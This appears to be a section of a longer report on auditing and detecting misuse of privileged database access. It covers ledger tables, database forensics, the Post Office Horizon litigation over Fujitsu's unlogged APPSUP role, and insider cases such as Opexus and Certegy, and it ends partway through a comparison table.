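Independent evidence on how much SQL Ledger slows a database is limited. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *LEDGERBENCH*, rebuilt SQL Ledger, Alibaba's LedgerDB and Amazon's QLDB from published descriptions, because the source code was not available, and ran simulated banking transactions on 16 servers. LedgerDB processed up to 1.4 times as many transactions a second as SQL Ledger and up to 2.4 times as many as QLDB. The study compared these systems only with each other, so it doesn't show how much slower SQL Ledger is than an ordinary database.

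Researchers found that updating the ledger and verifying data were the main bottleneck. SQL Ledger reduces this overhead by updating the ledger after the transaction and letting users verify it later, but tampering can go unnoticed in the meantime. They also point out that SQL Ledger does not protect its indexes with hashes, so it can't guarantee that a query returns the latest value.

In *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable*, a post on Microsoft's database blog, Vanhove (2026) reports that many customers turn on ledger tables but skip the verification against stored digests. He gives no figure. This problem is easier to fix than a backlog of monitoring alerts because the check is easy to run on a schedule.

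A successful verification can also be misleading. If the payroll DBA changes a salary with an ordinary command, SQL Ledger records it as a genuine transaction by the DBA, and verification passes. The table below assumes that the digests are out of the administrators' reach and that somebody runs the checks.

| Event | Hash-chained application trail | SQL Ledger on the salary table |
|---|---|---|
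| Someone alters an old entry | Verification fails | Verification fails |
| DBA changes a salary with an ordinary command | No entry, and verification passes | An entry for the change, and verification passes |
| System administrator edits a salary in the database file | No entry, and verification passes | Verification fails |
| DBA looks up a salary | No entry, and verification passes | No entry, and verification passes |
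| System administrator copies a backup | No entry, and verification passes | No entry, and verification passes |

SQL Ledger is a clear improvement for auditing changes, but it adds nothing for reads or copied backups. The payroll company would have a record of the DBA's update that the DBA could not remove undetected, although someone would still have to read it and ask who approved the change.

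*SoK*, a survey of database forensics (Lenard, Rasin and Wagner, 2026), reports that Oracle has tables that accept only new rows and link them by hash, while PostgreSQL and MySQL have no built-in equivalent. Each company also verifies the data in its own way, which makes it hard to compare the strength of the evidence.

A blockchain doesn't solve the problem of missing entries either. Ahmad, Saad and Mohaisen (2019), in *Secure and Transparent Audit Logs with BlockAudit*, copied an audit log to a network of peers that had to agree on each entry. Such a network can tolerate roughly 30% of its peers being dishonest. But the entries came from the part of the application that handles data access, so none of the peers would receive the DBA's direct change. The Post Office's Horizon system also had sealed audit files, and their completeness likewise depended on what went into them before they were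 sealed.

### Numbering events at the source

A simple way to detect missing entries is to number them. Securosis, a security research firm, describes adding a sequence number to each entry before hashing and signing it. If the payroll log goes from event 212 to event 214, event 213 is missing.

The system where an event happens has to assign its sequence number. If the log server numbers entries as they arrive, an entry lost on the way never gets a number and leaves no gap. Even with numbering at the source, losing the last few events of the day leaves no gap, so the source should also report its total at regular intervals. Some gaps don't mean an entry was lost, because many databases use up a number when a transaction fails. A company that logs failed transactions can identify these gaps quickly.

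Sequence numbers can reveal missing entries only for events logged through the path that issues the numbers. The DBA's change bypasses the payroll application and uses none of its numbers, so the clerk's next change gets the next number in order and no gap appears. The company could number events separately in the application, the database engine and the PAM gateway, but it would still miss changes made through a path it had overlooked. These checks work only if the people being audited don't control the counters.

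In *Integrity Coded Databases*, Kondratyuk, Rodden and colleagues (2018) used serial numbers to protect the data itself from a cloud provider's administrators. Each value carries a code that the owner makes with a secret key and a serial number, and the owner keeps a list of the serial numbers that are still valid. An administrator without the key couldn't produce a valid code for a salary of 64,000. Restoring an old salary along with its old code would also fail, because its serial number would no longer be on the list. However, Kondratyuk and colleagues did not try to guarantee that a query returns every matching row, which they considered very difficult.

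### Comparing two records

Matching database logs with PAM sessions is one way to compare two independent records. *Scalar DL*, by Yamada and Nemoto, applies a similar comparison to the data itself. Its software manages two copies of a database under separate administrators and detects misbehaviour as long as one copy has not been tampered with. If a payroll DBA changed a salary in one copy, the two copies would no longer match. The method requires a second database and a second team, and it wouldn't detect a DBA who only reads salaries.

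It is much harder to measure a log's overall completeness. Lenard and colleagues propose a "log coverage ratio", the percentage of a system's activity that its logs capture. In the first payroll example, with one change by a clerk, one by a DBA and one copied backup, the application trail covered one event in three, or 33%. The database log covered 67%, and all the logs together covered 100%. Calculating these percentages requires knowing the total number of events, which is given in the example but which a real investigator doesn't know.

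Lenard and colleagues suggest getting around this with staged tests. Researchers would insert a million records into a database, change and delete some of them, tamper with the logs and keep a list of everything they did. They could then score each database on how much an investigator could reconstruct. This is still a proposal, so buyers can't yet look up these scores as they can the results of standard speed tests.

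### Traces on disk

Database forensics compares the logs with the data physically stored on disk. When somebody deletes or changes a row, the old version often stays on the disk until the database reuses the space. If an investigator finds an old version of a row and no log entry explains the change, the log is incomplete or somebody has altered it.

Wagner, Rasin and colleagues built a tool called DBCarver that reads these pages directly from an image of the disk or memory, without using the database software. According to the survey by Lenard and colleagues, it reliably recovered current and deleted data from systems including Oracle, SQL Server, PostgreSQL and MySQL. Rasin and Wagner co-wrote the survey, so this is partly their own assessment. The tool can't recover data that the database has overwritten. It also takes a lot of computing power on large databases and requires knowledge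 of each product's storage format, which may change between versions.

Other researchers have used the logs that databases keep for crash recovery. Lenard and colleagues describe work by Frühwirt and colleagues, who rebuilt commands and data changes from MySQL's internal recovery log even when the ordinary logs were gone. Choi and colleagues found that pieces of SQL Server's transaction log survived in unused disk space after the log had been shortened. In another study, Lenard and colleagues found deleted rows in the backups of all five databases they tested.

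At the payroll company, last week's backup might still show a salary of 58,000. If the live database has 64,000 and neither the application trail nor the database log contains the change, an investigator has good evidence that the logs are incomplete. The backup doesn't identify the person responsible, but it narrows the time of the change to a week.

Lenard and colleagues note that the database's settings strongly affect how much evidence survives. A short retention period for transaction logs can destroy evidence before anyone looks for it, and routine maintenance that reclaims space can destroy it by accident. An organisation that suspects misuse should therefore preserve its logs, backups and disk images before doing any maintenance.

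Evidence on disk is little help in detecting reads, but evidence in memory can help for a short time. Nissan summarises a 2023 study he wrote with Wagner and Rasin, which found that operations such as reading a whole table leave distinctive, repeatable patterns in the memory where a database keeps recently used pages. An investigator can compare these patterns with the log to find unlogged queries. A pattern might show that somebody had read the entire salary table, but it wouldn't by itself identify that person.

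### Rebuilding recent commands from memory

Nissan's MemTraceDB recovers the text of recent commands from the memory of a running MySQL database. It looks for lists of connected users, each user's ten latest queries, and a longer list of queries from all users. It then matches the lists to try to work out who ran each query and in what order. Memory snapshots averaged 2.44 gigabytes and took about 20 seconds to make, and the analysis took another 26 seconds.

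The longer list held about 9,997 queries. When a test user ran 18,000, MySQL kept the first 9,996 or so and wrote each later query to the last slot, replacing the previous query. The final snapshot was missing roughly 8,000 queries. Regular snapshots aren't enough because the list doesn't drop its oldest queries to make room for new ones, so Nissan also had to clear it periodically.

The longest safe interval between snapshots is the list's capacity divided by the rate of queries:

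interval = 9,997 ÷ queries per unit of time

In Nissan's example, ten users each run three queries a minute, or 30 in total, so the list fills in about 333 minutes. A payroll database that ran 50 queries a second would fill it in about 200 seconds. The company would need 432 snapshots a day, taking up about a terabyte. At 500 queries a second, the list would fill in 20 seconds, which is as long as a snapshot takes, so the method could no longer keep up.

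| Total query rate | Longest interval between snapshots | Snapshots a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 a minute | About 333 minutes | 4 or 5 |
| 50 a second | About 200 seconds | About 432 |
| 500 a second | About 20 seconds | About 4,320, which is not practical |

MemTraceDB also has trouble connecting queries to people under heavy load. It correctly attributed all 300 queries when 30 users ran ten each, but it couldn't separate the queries of two users who each ran 9,000 at the same time. The system became unstable with 40 or more simultaneous users, and a test with 100 produced a damaged snapshot that the tool couldn't read. Nissan tested one version of MySQL, so capacity may differ in other versions.

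Snapshots miss some evidence no matter how often the company takes them. A restart or power cut wipes the memory. As in the database log, queries from the payroll application would appear under its service account, and copying a backup would leave no trace. The tool recovers commands but not the rows they returned, so an investigator might learn that a DBA had searched the salary table but not exactly which salaries the search returned.

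Someone other than the DBA should take the snapshots and store them securely, since they can contain unencrypted salaries. For a busy database, taking a snapshot as soon as anyone suspects misuse is more realistic than taking one every few minutes. That snapshot may still contain queries that somebody has removed from the log.

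## What did the Post Office Horizon case show about unlogged privileged access?

Branches of the UK Post Office keep their accounts on Horizon, a system that Fujitsu runs. Fujitsu kept a sealed audit trail of what people did at the counter, but it had poor records, or none, of what its own support staff and DBAs did in the Horizon database. In 2019 the High Court found that those staff could change a branch's accounts without the branch manager knowing. The court did not find that any of them had done so dishonestly, but the surviving records are too incomplete to rule it out.

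### Why the records mattered

Sub-postmasters run local Post Office branches under contract, and from late 1999 Horizon replaced their paper accounts. In *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, Fraser (2019), the High Court judge in the later litigation, traced Horizon to an abandoned project for paying welfare benefits by card. He put Horizon's workload at about 6 million transactions a day.

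Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. Every four or five weeks, the sub-postmaster counted what was there and entered the totals. If cash was missing, the sub-postmaster had to make up the difference, although they could ask for time to pay sums over £150. They couldn't record in Horizon that they disputed the figure, and they couldn't trade in the next period until they had completed the statement for the current one.

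Faults in the software produced many false shortfalls, and hundreds of sub-postmasters faced prosecution for theft, fraud or false accounting. The BBC reports that more than 900 were wrongly accused. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, and that a public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result.

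A shortfall in a branch's accounts pointed to the people working there if nobody else could have changed the accounts. But if Fujitsu's staff could have changed them, the Post Office needed a record of what those staff had done before it could rule them out as the cause. When Alan Bates and other sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, one of the main disputes was therefore whether such access existed and whether anyone had logged it. The court held a separate trial about Horizon in 2019, in which Coyne was the IT expert for the sub-postmasters and Worden was the IT expert for the Post Office.

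### What the sealed audit trail covered

Fujitsu replaced the original system with Horizon Online, which reached most branches by 31 August 2010. In *Fourth Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, Patterson (2024) told the inquiry on Fujitsu's behalf that counters now sent their data directly to the data centre. Software there used the data to update a central branch database.

The audit design appears in a Fujitsu note by Jenkins (2017), *Database Security in Horizon Online*. In outline, it worked like this:

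1. When a clerk logs on, the counter creates a secret signing key for that session and sends the data centre a matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them.
2. The counter signs each message that could affect the branch's accounts and gives it the next number in a sequence.
3. The data centre stores the message in a log table in the branch database.
4. During the following night, the system copies the day's messages into files and seals each file with a code calculated from its entire contents. A separate database holds the seals.
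5. When somebody retrieves the files, software checks the seals and signatures and looks for missing or repeated numbers.

The design was careful in that the counters numbered messages at the source and, as Jenkins wrote, Fujitsu's privileged users had no access to the sealed files. But because the seal was a nightly digest, it did not protect the current day's entries. The court also heard that the audit store had gaps and duplicates, so even the record of counter activity was imperfect.

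The larger problem was that the audit trail could contain only "events which originated at the counter", as Worden told the court and Fraser (2019) accepted in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*. A DBA's direct change to the database does not originate at the counter, so it leaves no gap in the numbering. Worden meant the restriction as a strength, because it kept other material out of the evidence.

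Horizon calculated the branch's accounts from other tables in the same database, not from the message log. A direct change to those tables could therefore alter what a sub-postmaster appeared to owe while the sealed files still passed every check.

Jenkins answered that someone could recalculate the accounts from the sealed messages and compare the result with the branch's reports, which would expose a change made anywhere else. He was right, and this is a better safeguard than many companies have. But it only helps if somebody makes the comparison, and the Post Office was reluctant to consult the sealed data even in serious disputes. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above an annual allowance, and some Post Office documents suggest that this discouraged requests.

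In October 2012, the Post Office's management data indicated that the sub-postmaster at Lepton had reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. He denied it but paid the money, and brought in a forensic accountant because he thought his reputation was at stake. When Fujitsu finally consulted the audit data, it found that he had not reversed the payment. Fraser pointed out that if the sub-postmaster had paid and let the matter drop, the Post Office would have kept money it was not owed.

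### A support role with rights over everything

Several groups at Fujitsu had direct access to the branch database, including DBAs, system administrators and the Software Support Centre, which handled difficult faults. The most contentious access was through a database role called APPSUP. According to Fujitsu's *RA Report* (2021), a description of its remote access controls, the role gives full rights to read and write data in all of Horizon's Oracle databases. The experts agreed at the trial that anyone with the role could do more or less whatever they wanted.

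Fujitsu had designed APPSUP as break-glass access. Support staff were supposed to have a read-only role and to receive APPSUP temporarily, with the security team's authorisation, for emergency changes. In practice the whole support centre held it. Fujitsu recorded the mistake in a fault ticket opened in February 2011. An entry from that August described the role as "extremely powerful", and one from September described any unaudited write access to the branch database as a security breach. The ticket also recorded that the customer did not know about the problem, which Fraser took to mean that Fujitsu had not told the Post Office.

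Five years later, Fujitsu still had not removed the role. Fraser's appendix says the excessive permissions ended in 2012, but internal emails collected in Beardmore (2016), *9b*, show staff discussing in August 2016 how to take APPSUP away from people who held it permanently. Beardmore, who was responsible for the platform, wrote that the earlier fix "seems to have withered" after the test team rejected it. Staff returned to the subject only because the accountancy firm Deloitte was auditing the controls.

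The obstacles to removing the APPSUP role were ordinary. A senior colleague wanted it removed but warned that another team might need overtime to set up access at night and that the response to urgent faults could be slower. Somebody also had to write an approval process and find another way to do several routine jobs that relied on the role. DBAs raised similar objections to Oracle Database Vault. Such objections are reasonable grounds for not removing the role overnight, but they don't explain a delay of more than five years.

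The emails also show that an auditor could easily have received a wrong answer. On the day that one employee listed tasks for which the support centre needed APPSUP, another drafted a reply to Deloitte calling it "a legacy role not used by the SSC" (the support centre). The draft still needed colleagues' agreement, and the emails don't show whether anyone sent it. It may have been an honest misunderstanding, since the employee who wrote it was working from design documents that did not match what Fujitsu had set up. An auditor who relied only on those documents would have made the same mistake, but could have avoided it by asking for a list of the accounts that held the role.

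### Fujitsu's argument that it would notice

Deloitte had concluded that a limited number of privileged users could, in theory, have enough access to add or alter transactions. In the 2017 note, Jenkins accepted that unauthorised changes to the audit trail were "theoretically possible (as in all IT systems)". He argued that they would be very difficult to make and that Fujitsu would almost certainly detect them.

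He gave several reasons. Since July 2015, the database had recorded every command a privileged user ran, with the person's ID and the time, and had sent these entries to the sealed store each night. Before that, it had recorded only when privileged users logged on and off, but Fujitsu could compare those times with the paperwork for approved changes to look for unauthorised sessions. Horizon also held records, not money, so a dishonest employee would still have to get cash out of a branch. And sub-postmasters checked their tills daily, so a false balance should be obvious to them.

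The point about money makes large-scale theft by Fujitsu's staff unlikely, and nothing in the judgment contradicts it. However, it applies only to somebody who wants to profit. A support engineer who enters the wrong amount while repairing a damaged account will make the branch's balance wrong without taking any cash.

The argument about sub-postmasters' daily checks is much weaker. Sub-postmasters did notice that their balances were wrong, and many reported it, but the Post Office treated them as the main suspects and held them responsible for the difference.

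Jenkins conceded that Fujitsu did not regularly examine the database audit tables, although an external audit had recently checked them and reported no issues. Comparing the logs with approved changes also required good records of those changes. Fraser found that Fujitsu's records of changes to branch data were piecemeal and that staff had written a significant share of them after the event. In many cases the person who raised a change was also supposed to monitor it, which defeats separation of duties.

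### What the High Court found

In his judgment of 16 December 2019, Fraser found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transaction data, apply fixes that might affect branch accounts, and rebuild a branch's data, all without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent. The Post Office had a more limited power to insert transactions, which required someone to be physically present in the branch.

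He then considered whether Fujitsu had controlled and recorded this access. Some controls on permissions existed, but he judged them inadequate and described the most powerful roles as "effectively unaudited." The logs of privileged users had large gaps:

| Period | What the logs contained | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2009 | Nothing, because there were no such logs | Nothing about who had connected |
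| 2009 to July 2015 | Times when privileged users logged on and off | Who was connected and when, but not what they did |
| After July 2015 | More detail, but too little to be useful evidence of remote access, according to both experts | Not much |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the 2017 note, in which Fujitsu described a full record of commands from July 2015. The experts' view deserves more weight, because the Post Office's own expert shared it and Fujitsu had an interest in defending its logs. A log can also contain the text of every command and still be of little use if nobody can tell from it why someone ran a command or what it did to a particular branch.

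Coyne established that Fujitsu's staff had used APPSUP 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Worden's review of the logs was consistent with this, and he equated it to about one person using the role each working day, a high rate for a role meant for emergencies. Fujitsu's witnesses described the use as support work but could give very little detail, and they had not studied the logs closely. Many of the uses may have been harmless, but in the logs from before July 2015, a session in which an engineer tidied up old reports would look the same as one in which an engineer changed a balance.

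Nobody can say how often staff used such access before 2009. Fraser estimated about once a day over the life of the system, based only on the records that existed. He thought the experts' inability to answer such a simple question was evidence of inadequate record-keeping.

Fujitsu had been warned about the weak controls. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young reported them in its 2011 audit, and they had been known even before that. Fraser found that Fujitsu did not correct them promptly, and that they seem to have lasted until about 2017, about six years after the audit.

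The most damaging finding was that a transaction inserted by Fujitsu could appear to be the sub-postmaster's own. Before the trial, the two sides disagreed about whether a sub-postmaster could tell that Fujitsu had inserted a transaction. In the original Horizon, an inserted message was supposed to carry an identifying number outside the range for branch counters, which was the basis for the 2017 note's claim that any insertion would be clearly visible. Roll, who had worked on the system for Fujitsu in its early years, gave evidence that this was not always so, and Fujitsu's witnesses eventually accepted his account. Godeseth, Horizon's chief architect and a contributor to the 2017 note, confirmed that such a transaction would look as though the sub-postmaster had made it.

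This is worse than the gap in the payroll example, where the DBA's change leaves an unexplained discrepancy. In Horizon, an investigator could find an explanation that seemed complete but pointed to the wrong person.

Sub-postmasters had little chance of discovering this themselves. They could see their transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60, and might have to print them on long till rolls. They couldn't see the back-end systems at all. Fraser wrote that Fujitsu had tried to conceal its powers from the court until shortly before the trial, and might not have fully disclosed them to the Post Office. As a result, the Post Office had made misleading public statements. An organisation that outsources its database therefore needs its own list of who can change the data, because it can't ask for logs of access it doesn't know about.

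### What Fujitsu changed

The Post Office asked for an audit of Horizon in August 2020, and in response Fujitsu described its current controls in February 2021. By then the APPSUP role was much closer to its original design. Support staff no longer held it by default. Three Post Office teams had to approve each use, followed by Fujitsu's service operations and security teams. System administrators then granted the role to a named person for a limited time and removed it afterwards. A second member of the support centre watched the work, and both names were recorded on the ticket.

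Use of the role fell to an average of about two uses a month in 2020, according to Fujitsu. The earlier total of 2,175 uses over ten years averages about 18 a month, so use fell by nearly 90% if the company counted in the same way. The fall suggests that most of the earlier use was unnecessary, or at least that staff could do the work with less powerful tools. One of these, the Transaction Correction Tool, writes an audit record every time somebody uses it.

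But the approvals improved more than the monitoring did:

| Control | What Fujitsu reported in 2021 | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Five approvals for each use of APPSUP | Fujitsu still recommended writing the procedure down formally, because parts of it rested on emails and discussions |
| Witness | A second person watches the change | Less likely outside working hours, although such use was extremely rare |
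| Database logging | The system copies database events to the audit archive | DBAs could switch logging settings on and off |
| List of who has access | Managers confirm it every month | Staff kept it with spreadsheets, email and a small desktop database |
| Review of activity | A monthly security report to the Post Office | No specialist tool for analysing the logs |

The lack of an analysis tool is probably the most serious of these. Fujitsu said that the logs were extremely large and mixed privileged activity with everything else, and that checking them by hand would be "practically unworkable". Fujitsu and the Post Office had discussed buying suitable software many times over the years but had never done so. Ten years after Ernst & Young's warning, Fujitsu was collecting the logs but still had no practical way to review them thoroughly.

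The DBAs' control over logging settings matters less if someone else can see when they change those settings. Fujitsu said that any privileged change to the live system needed the Post Office's approval, but that rule only constrains people who follow it. An alarm for changes to the logging settings would be an inexpensive improvement, but the report does not describe one.

Fujitsu also stated that the Transaction Correction Tool was "the only way that Fujitsu can insert transactions," but it described APPSUP as giving full rights to write data in every Oracle database. Both statements can be true only if "can" means "is permitted to." This ambiguity is common in descriptions of access controls, and it had already caused trouble at the trial. Anyone reading such a document should ask whether "cannot" means that the technology prevents an action or that policy forbids it.

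The fall in APPSUP use also leaves out database, Windows and Unix administrators, who continued to use their own privileged access regularly to keep the systems running. Fujitsu added that other suppliers, such as Verizon and Atos, might have privileged access that it was neither responsible for nor aware of. An outside audit covering April to December 2019 had reported no deviations in the three remote-access controls it examined. That is reassuring about those controls but is little evidence about access that nobody had listed.

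### Capability, poor records and misuse

There is very strong evidence that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts. The experts for both sides agreed on the breadth of the APPSUP role, and Fujitsu's own architect confirmed that inserted transactions could appear under a sub-postmaster's name. The evidence of poor record-keeping is equally strong.

Fraser also found that use of the access had actually affected the reliability of branch accounts on some occasions. This does not by itself show misuse, since a support engineer who corrects a corrupted record also changes the branch's accounts, and may do so with good reason and with the sub-postmaster's agreement.

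Deliberate misuse remains unproved. The questions the parties had agreed for the trial covered what Fujitsu's staff could do, how often they did it and what records existed, but not whether anyone had acted dishonestly. Fraser left the individual claims for later. Most of the judgment concerns faulty software, and he found specific evidence of about 30 bugs that could have affected branch accounts. Horizon is therefore much better evidence of what happens when an organisation cannot show what its administrators did than of administrators tampering with data.

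Without logs of privileged access, neither a sub-postmaster nor an honest engineer can prove whether somebody at Fujitsu caused a shortfall. That uncertainty should have counted against the prosecutions, since a prosecutor has to exclude other reasonable explanations. But sub-postmasters bore most of the cost, because they had to make good the shortfall before they could carry on trading, while the company that had failed to keep the logs did not have to pay. An organisation has less incentive to log its privileged users when outsiders will be blamed for what the missing logs leave unexplained.

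The public inquiry, which began in September 2020, may add to these findings. According to Patterson, it asked Fujitsu to explain how its employees had used privileged access to correct transaction data and branch accounts from 1999 onwards. The first volume of the inquiry's final report, published on 8 July 2025, focuses on the scandal's human impact and on redress (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025).

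The rest of the report is late. The Post Office's *Horizon & Inquiry* gives 2026 as the expected date for the second volume, but Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the inquiry had told participants the volume was highly unlikely to reach parliament before September. The inquiry appears not to have published it by the start of December 2026, so the 2019 judgment remains the main official finding on remote access. The police investigation is also unfinished. BBC and Law Gazette headlines, collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, put the number of suspects at 15. The possible offences include perjury, which concerns testimony in court rather than actions in the database.

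## How has abuse of privileged access come to light elsewhere?

Horizon's records were too poor to establish whether Fujitsu's staff had misused their access. In several other cases, investigators did establish what happened. The abuse usually came to light because a system stopped working or somebody outside the organisation noticed the effects. None of the cases below appears to have begun with a routine review of administrators' logs, although logs often helped to identify the person afterwards. These cases exclude abuse that was never discovered, so they probably make abuse look easier to detect than it is.

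### Opexus: about 96 databases in an hour

Opexus, a company in Washington, sells software that US agencies use to handle freedom of information requests, audits and investigations. It served more than 45 federal agencies and stored some of their data on its own servers. Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked there as engineers until 18 February 2025, when the company dismissed them in an online meeting. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion of U.S. Government Databases*, they then deleted about 96 databases of government information.

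Opexus hired the brothers without knowing that they had pleaded guilty in 2015 to offences that included conspiring to access a government computer without authorisation. Bloomberg News' *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025) reports that the convictions surfaced only when the agency that insures US bank deposits vetted Sohaib for work on its data. In CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins accused of insider breach*, the company said that its checks went back seven years. It hired the brothers more than eight years after their guilty pleas. It has since extended the checks to ten years, which would have covered the pleas.

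The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives a timeline of the afternoon. At about 4:50 p.m. Opexus disabled Sohaib's Windows account and remote network connection. He tried to log in five minutes later and failed. Muneeb's account still worked, and between 4:56 and 5:52 he deleted the databases, including one that the Department of Homeland Security was using. At 6:22, about an hour and a half after his dismissal, he began copying 1,805 files from his company laptop to a USB drive. The files belonged to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints of discrimination at work.

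Two brothers lost the same job in the same meeting. The company had disabled only one brother's account, and he could do nothing on its network. Disabling both accounts before the meeting would probably have saved the databases, but it might not have protected the 1,805 files, because they were already on the laptop.

This abuse was likely to be discovered quickly. Two systems failed, and agencies contacted Opexus about the outages. Sohaib also emailed dozens of government employees that day to complain about the company's security, and claimed that everyone used the same username and password to reach the databases. By late February, Opexus had told its customers that "two disgruntled employees" had deleted databases. The brothers had tried to destroy evidence, including logs, but investigators could still trace the deletions to Muneeb's account and time many of his actions to the minute.

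The first count of deleted databases was still too low. Mandiant, the security company that investigated for Opexus's side, reported more than 30, about a third of the prosecutors' later figure, though the two may have counted differently. Some agencies told requesters that they had lost every information request filed in the four days from 14 February, which would fit a recovery from a backup several days old. A year later, in *Letter to Opexus on cyber breach* (2026), the chairman of the Senate HELP Committee was still asking whether Opexus had recovered the databases and why it had not immediately cut off both employees' access.

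Customers also had to rely on the supplier's description of its own records, as the Post Office did with Fujitsu. Bloomberg News quotes an email in which Opexus told agencies there was "no evidence that the former insiders exfiltrated sensitive customer information", but Mandiant's report described the 1,805 copied files. One agency's security staff compared the two and concluded that the contradiction raised serious doubts about the company's claims. Agencies that had seen only the email could not make that comparison.

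### The password lookup before the deletions

The deletions were the most visible thing the brothers did, but a smaller act on 1 February is closer to the central problem of this report. Muneeb asked his brother Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint through the EEOC's public website, which Opexus maintained. Sohaib queried the database, found the password in readable form and passed it on. The password was then used to open that person's email account.

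This was a single read by direct access, which changed no data and caused no outage. There is no sign that anyone at Opexus reacted to it in the 17 days before the brothers lost their jobs. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, presents the lookup as the reason for the dismissals, but the Justice Department attributes them to the company's discovery of Sohaib's criminal record. Mandiant found no malicious activity by the brothers beyond the February deletions and copying. The lookup became public more than nine months later, as a charge in an indictment dated 13 November 2025.

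Sohaib had misused read access before. As an IT support contractor at the State Department, he had taken passport and visa information on friends, a former employer and a federal agent who was investigating him.

The lookup was also part of a wider misuse of other people's accounts. According to the indictment, Muneeb took about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network and used them to get into victims' email accounts in hundreds of instances. He was still using other people's accounts on 1 December 2025, when he booked a flight with a victim's airline miles. Police arrested the brothers two days later, according to the Justice Department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*. The deletions had come to light almost at once, but the harm from the copied passwords continued for months.

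A better log would have helped here, but storing only well-made hashes of the passwords would have helped more. A website can check a password against its hash without keeping the password, and an administrator who looks up the hash learns very little unless the password is easy to guess.

Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing a firearm. He faces up to 21 years in prison. The court first set his sentencing for 9 September. The case page now lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but doesn't say which brother it is for. Neither sentence appears to have been made public by the start of December.

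### Certegy and Bangladesh Bank: a second party had the evidence

Certegy Check Services, a Florida company, advised shops on whether to accept customers' cheques. One of its senior DBAs copied consumers' records over several years and sold them to a data broker, which resold them for marketing. The company eventually put the number of records at about 8.5 million.

In 2007, a retailer told Certegy that some of its customers had started to receive marketing calls and letters after paying by cheque. Certegy investigated and could not find a breach in its own systems, so it called in the US Secret Service, which traced the data from a marketing firm back to the Certegy DBA. He pleaded guilty, and in 2008 a federal judge sentenced him to four years and nine months in prison.

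The DBA's job gave him legitimate access to the data, so a search for signs of a break-in was unlikely to find him. If he had kept the records or sold them to someone more discreet, the retailer would have seen no sign of the theft. Companies can slightly improve their chances of noticing a leak by planting invented customers in a database, each with a real address or phone number that appears nowhere else. A letter to one of them is good evidence of a leak, although it doesn't identify who leaked the data.

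The attackers at Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, were outsiders who had gained insiders' access. In February 2016 they used the bank's connection to SWIFT, the international payment messaging network, to order transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. About $81 million reached the Philippines. US prosecutors later attributed the theft to hackers working for North Korea and traced the first intrusion to about a year before the theft.

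The security company BAE Systems analysed malware that it linked to the theft. The malware could change records in the database beneath the bank's SWIFT software and interfere with the printed confirmations, which hid the transfers from staff. Employees first noticed that a printer had stopped working. When they got it working again, about two days after the fraudulent orders, it printed queries from New York about payments they had never made.

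Schneier and Kelsey had suggested using a printer to keep a log that an attacker can't erase. In Dhaka the printer received its data from a machine that the attackers controlled, so it could protect only what had already been printed. The useful second record was in New York, where the Federal Reserve had its own copy of every order, which nobody in Dhaka could alter. The first payments still went through because that copy had to be compared with what staff in Dhaka had intended, and the comparison came too late.

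### Ubiquiti: a suspect on the investigating team

Ubiquiti makes networking equipment and keeps much of its data with cloud providers. In December 2020 a senior developer who had administrator rights to its cloud accounts downloaded large amounts of confidential data. He then posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded nearly $2 million. Colleagues noticed the intrusion before the end of the month, and the company put him on the team that investigated it.

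He had taken steps to hide his identity and limit the logs, but his home internet address appeared in the records during a brief lapse. The FBI searched his home in March 2021. He pleaded guilty in 2023, and a judge in New York sentenced him to six years in prison.

The logs helped considerably to expose the abuse in this case, but partly because he had made a mistake. The company had also given a suspect a view of the inquiry. That is an easy error to make, since the people who best understand a system often have the most power over it. An organisation investigating possible misuse by an administrator should have somebody outside that group lead the work and preserve the logs, even if the administrators have to explain what the entries mean.

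### The labor board: an allegation about logging

The National Labor Relations Board handles disputes between US employers, workers and unions. In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, an IT worker there, filed a whistleblower disclosure about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. He alleged that DOGE staff had demanded highly privileged accounts whose activity the agency would not log, and that an unusual amount of data had later left its systems.

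The agency denied it, saying that DOGE had neither requested nor received access to its systems and that an internal investigation had found no breach. In May 2025, NPR (2025) reported that the agency's inspector general had opened an investigation.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since published a narrower review. *Department of Government Efficiency*, released in April 2026, covers 16 April to 25 July 2025, when formal agreements assigned DOGE staff to the board. GAO's auditors checked access requests, interviewed agency staff and reviewed sign-in logs. According to the website Legis1, they found that DOGE staff did not log in to the board's systems during that period.

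Berulis's allegations concern the weeks before those agreements began. GAO left that period out to avoid overlapping with the inspector general's investigation, which had produced no published findings when the GAO report appeared. The finding therefore neither supports nor refutes him. The claims that someone demanded unlogged accounts, that the agency created them and that someone used them to remove data all remain allegations.

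If such accounts did exist, an ordinary log review could not show whether anyone had used them because, as in Zhao's proof, the log would be identical either way. Investigators would need evidence from another layer, such as records of account creation, the cloud provider's logs or measurements of network traffic.

An agency can prepare for this with little effort by requiring a written request for any account exempt from logging, sending a copy to someone outside the IT department and refusing verbal requests. If the board had been able to produce a complete register of these requests, it could have supported its denial with evidence, and Berulis could have pointed to a specific entry or omission.

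### The cases side by side

| Case | Access held | Records that existed | What exposed it | Time until discovery |
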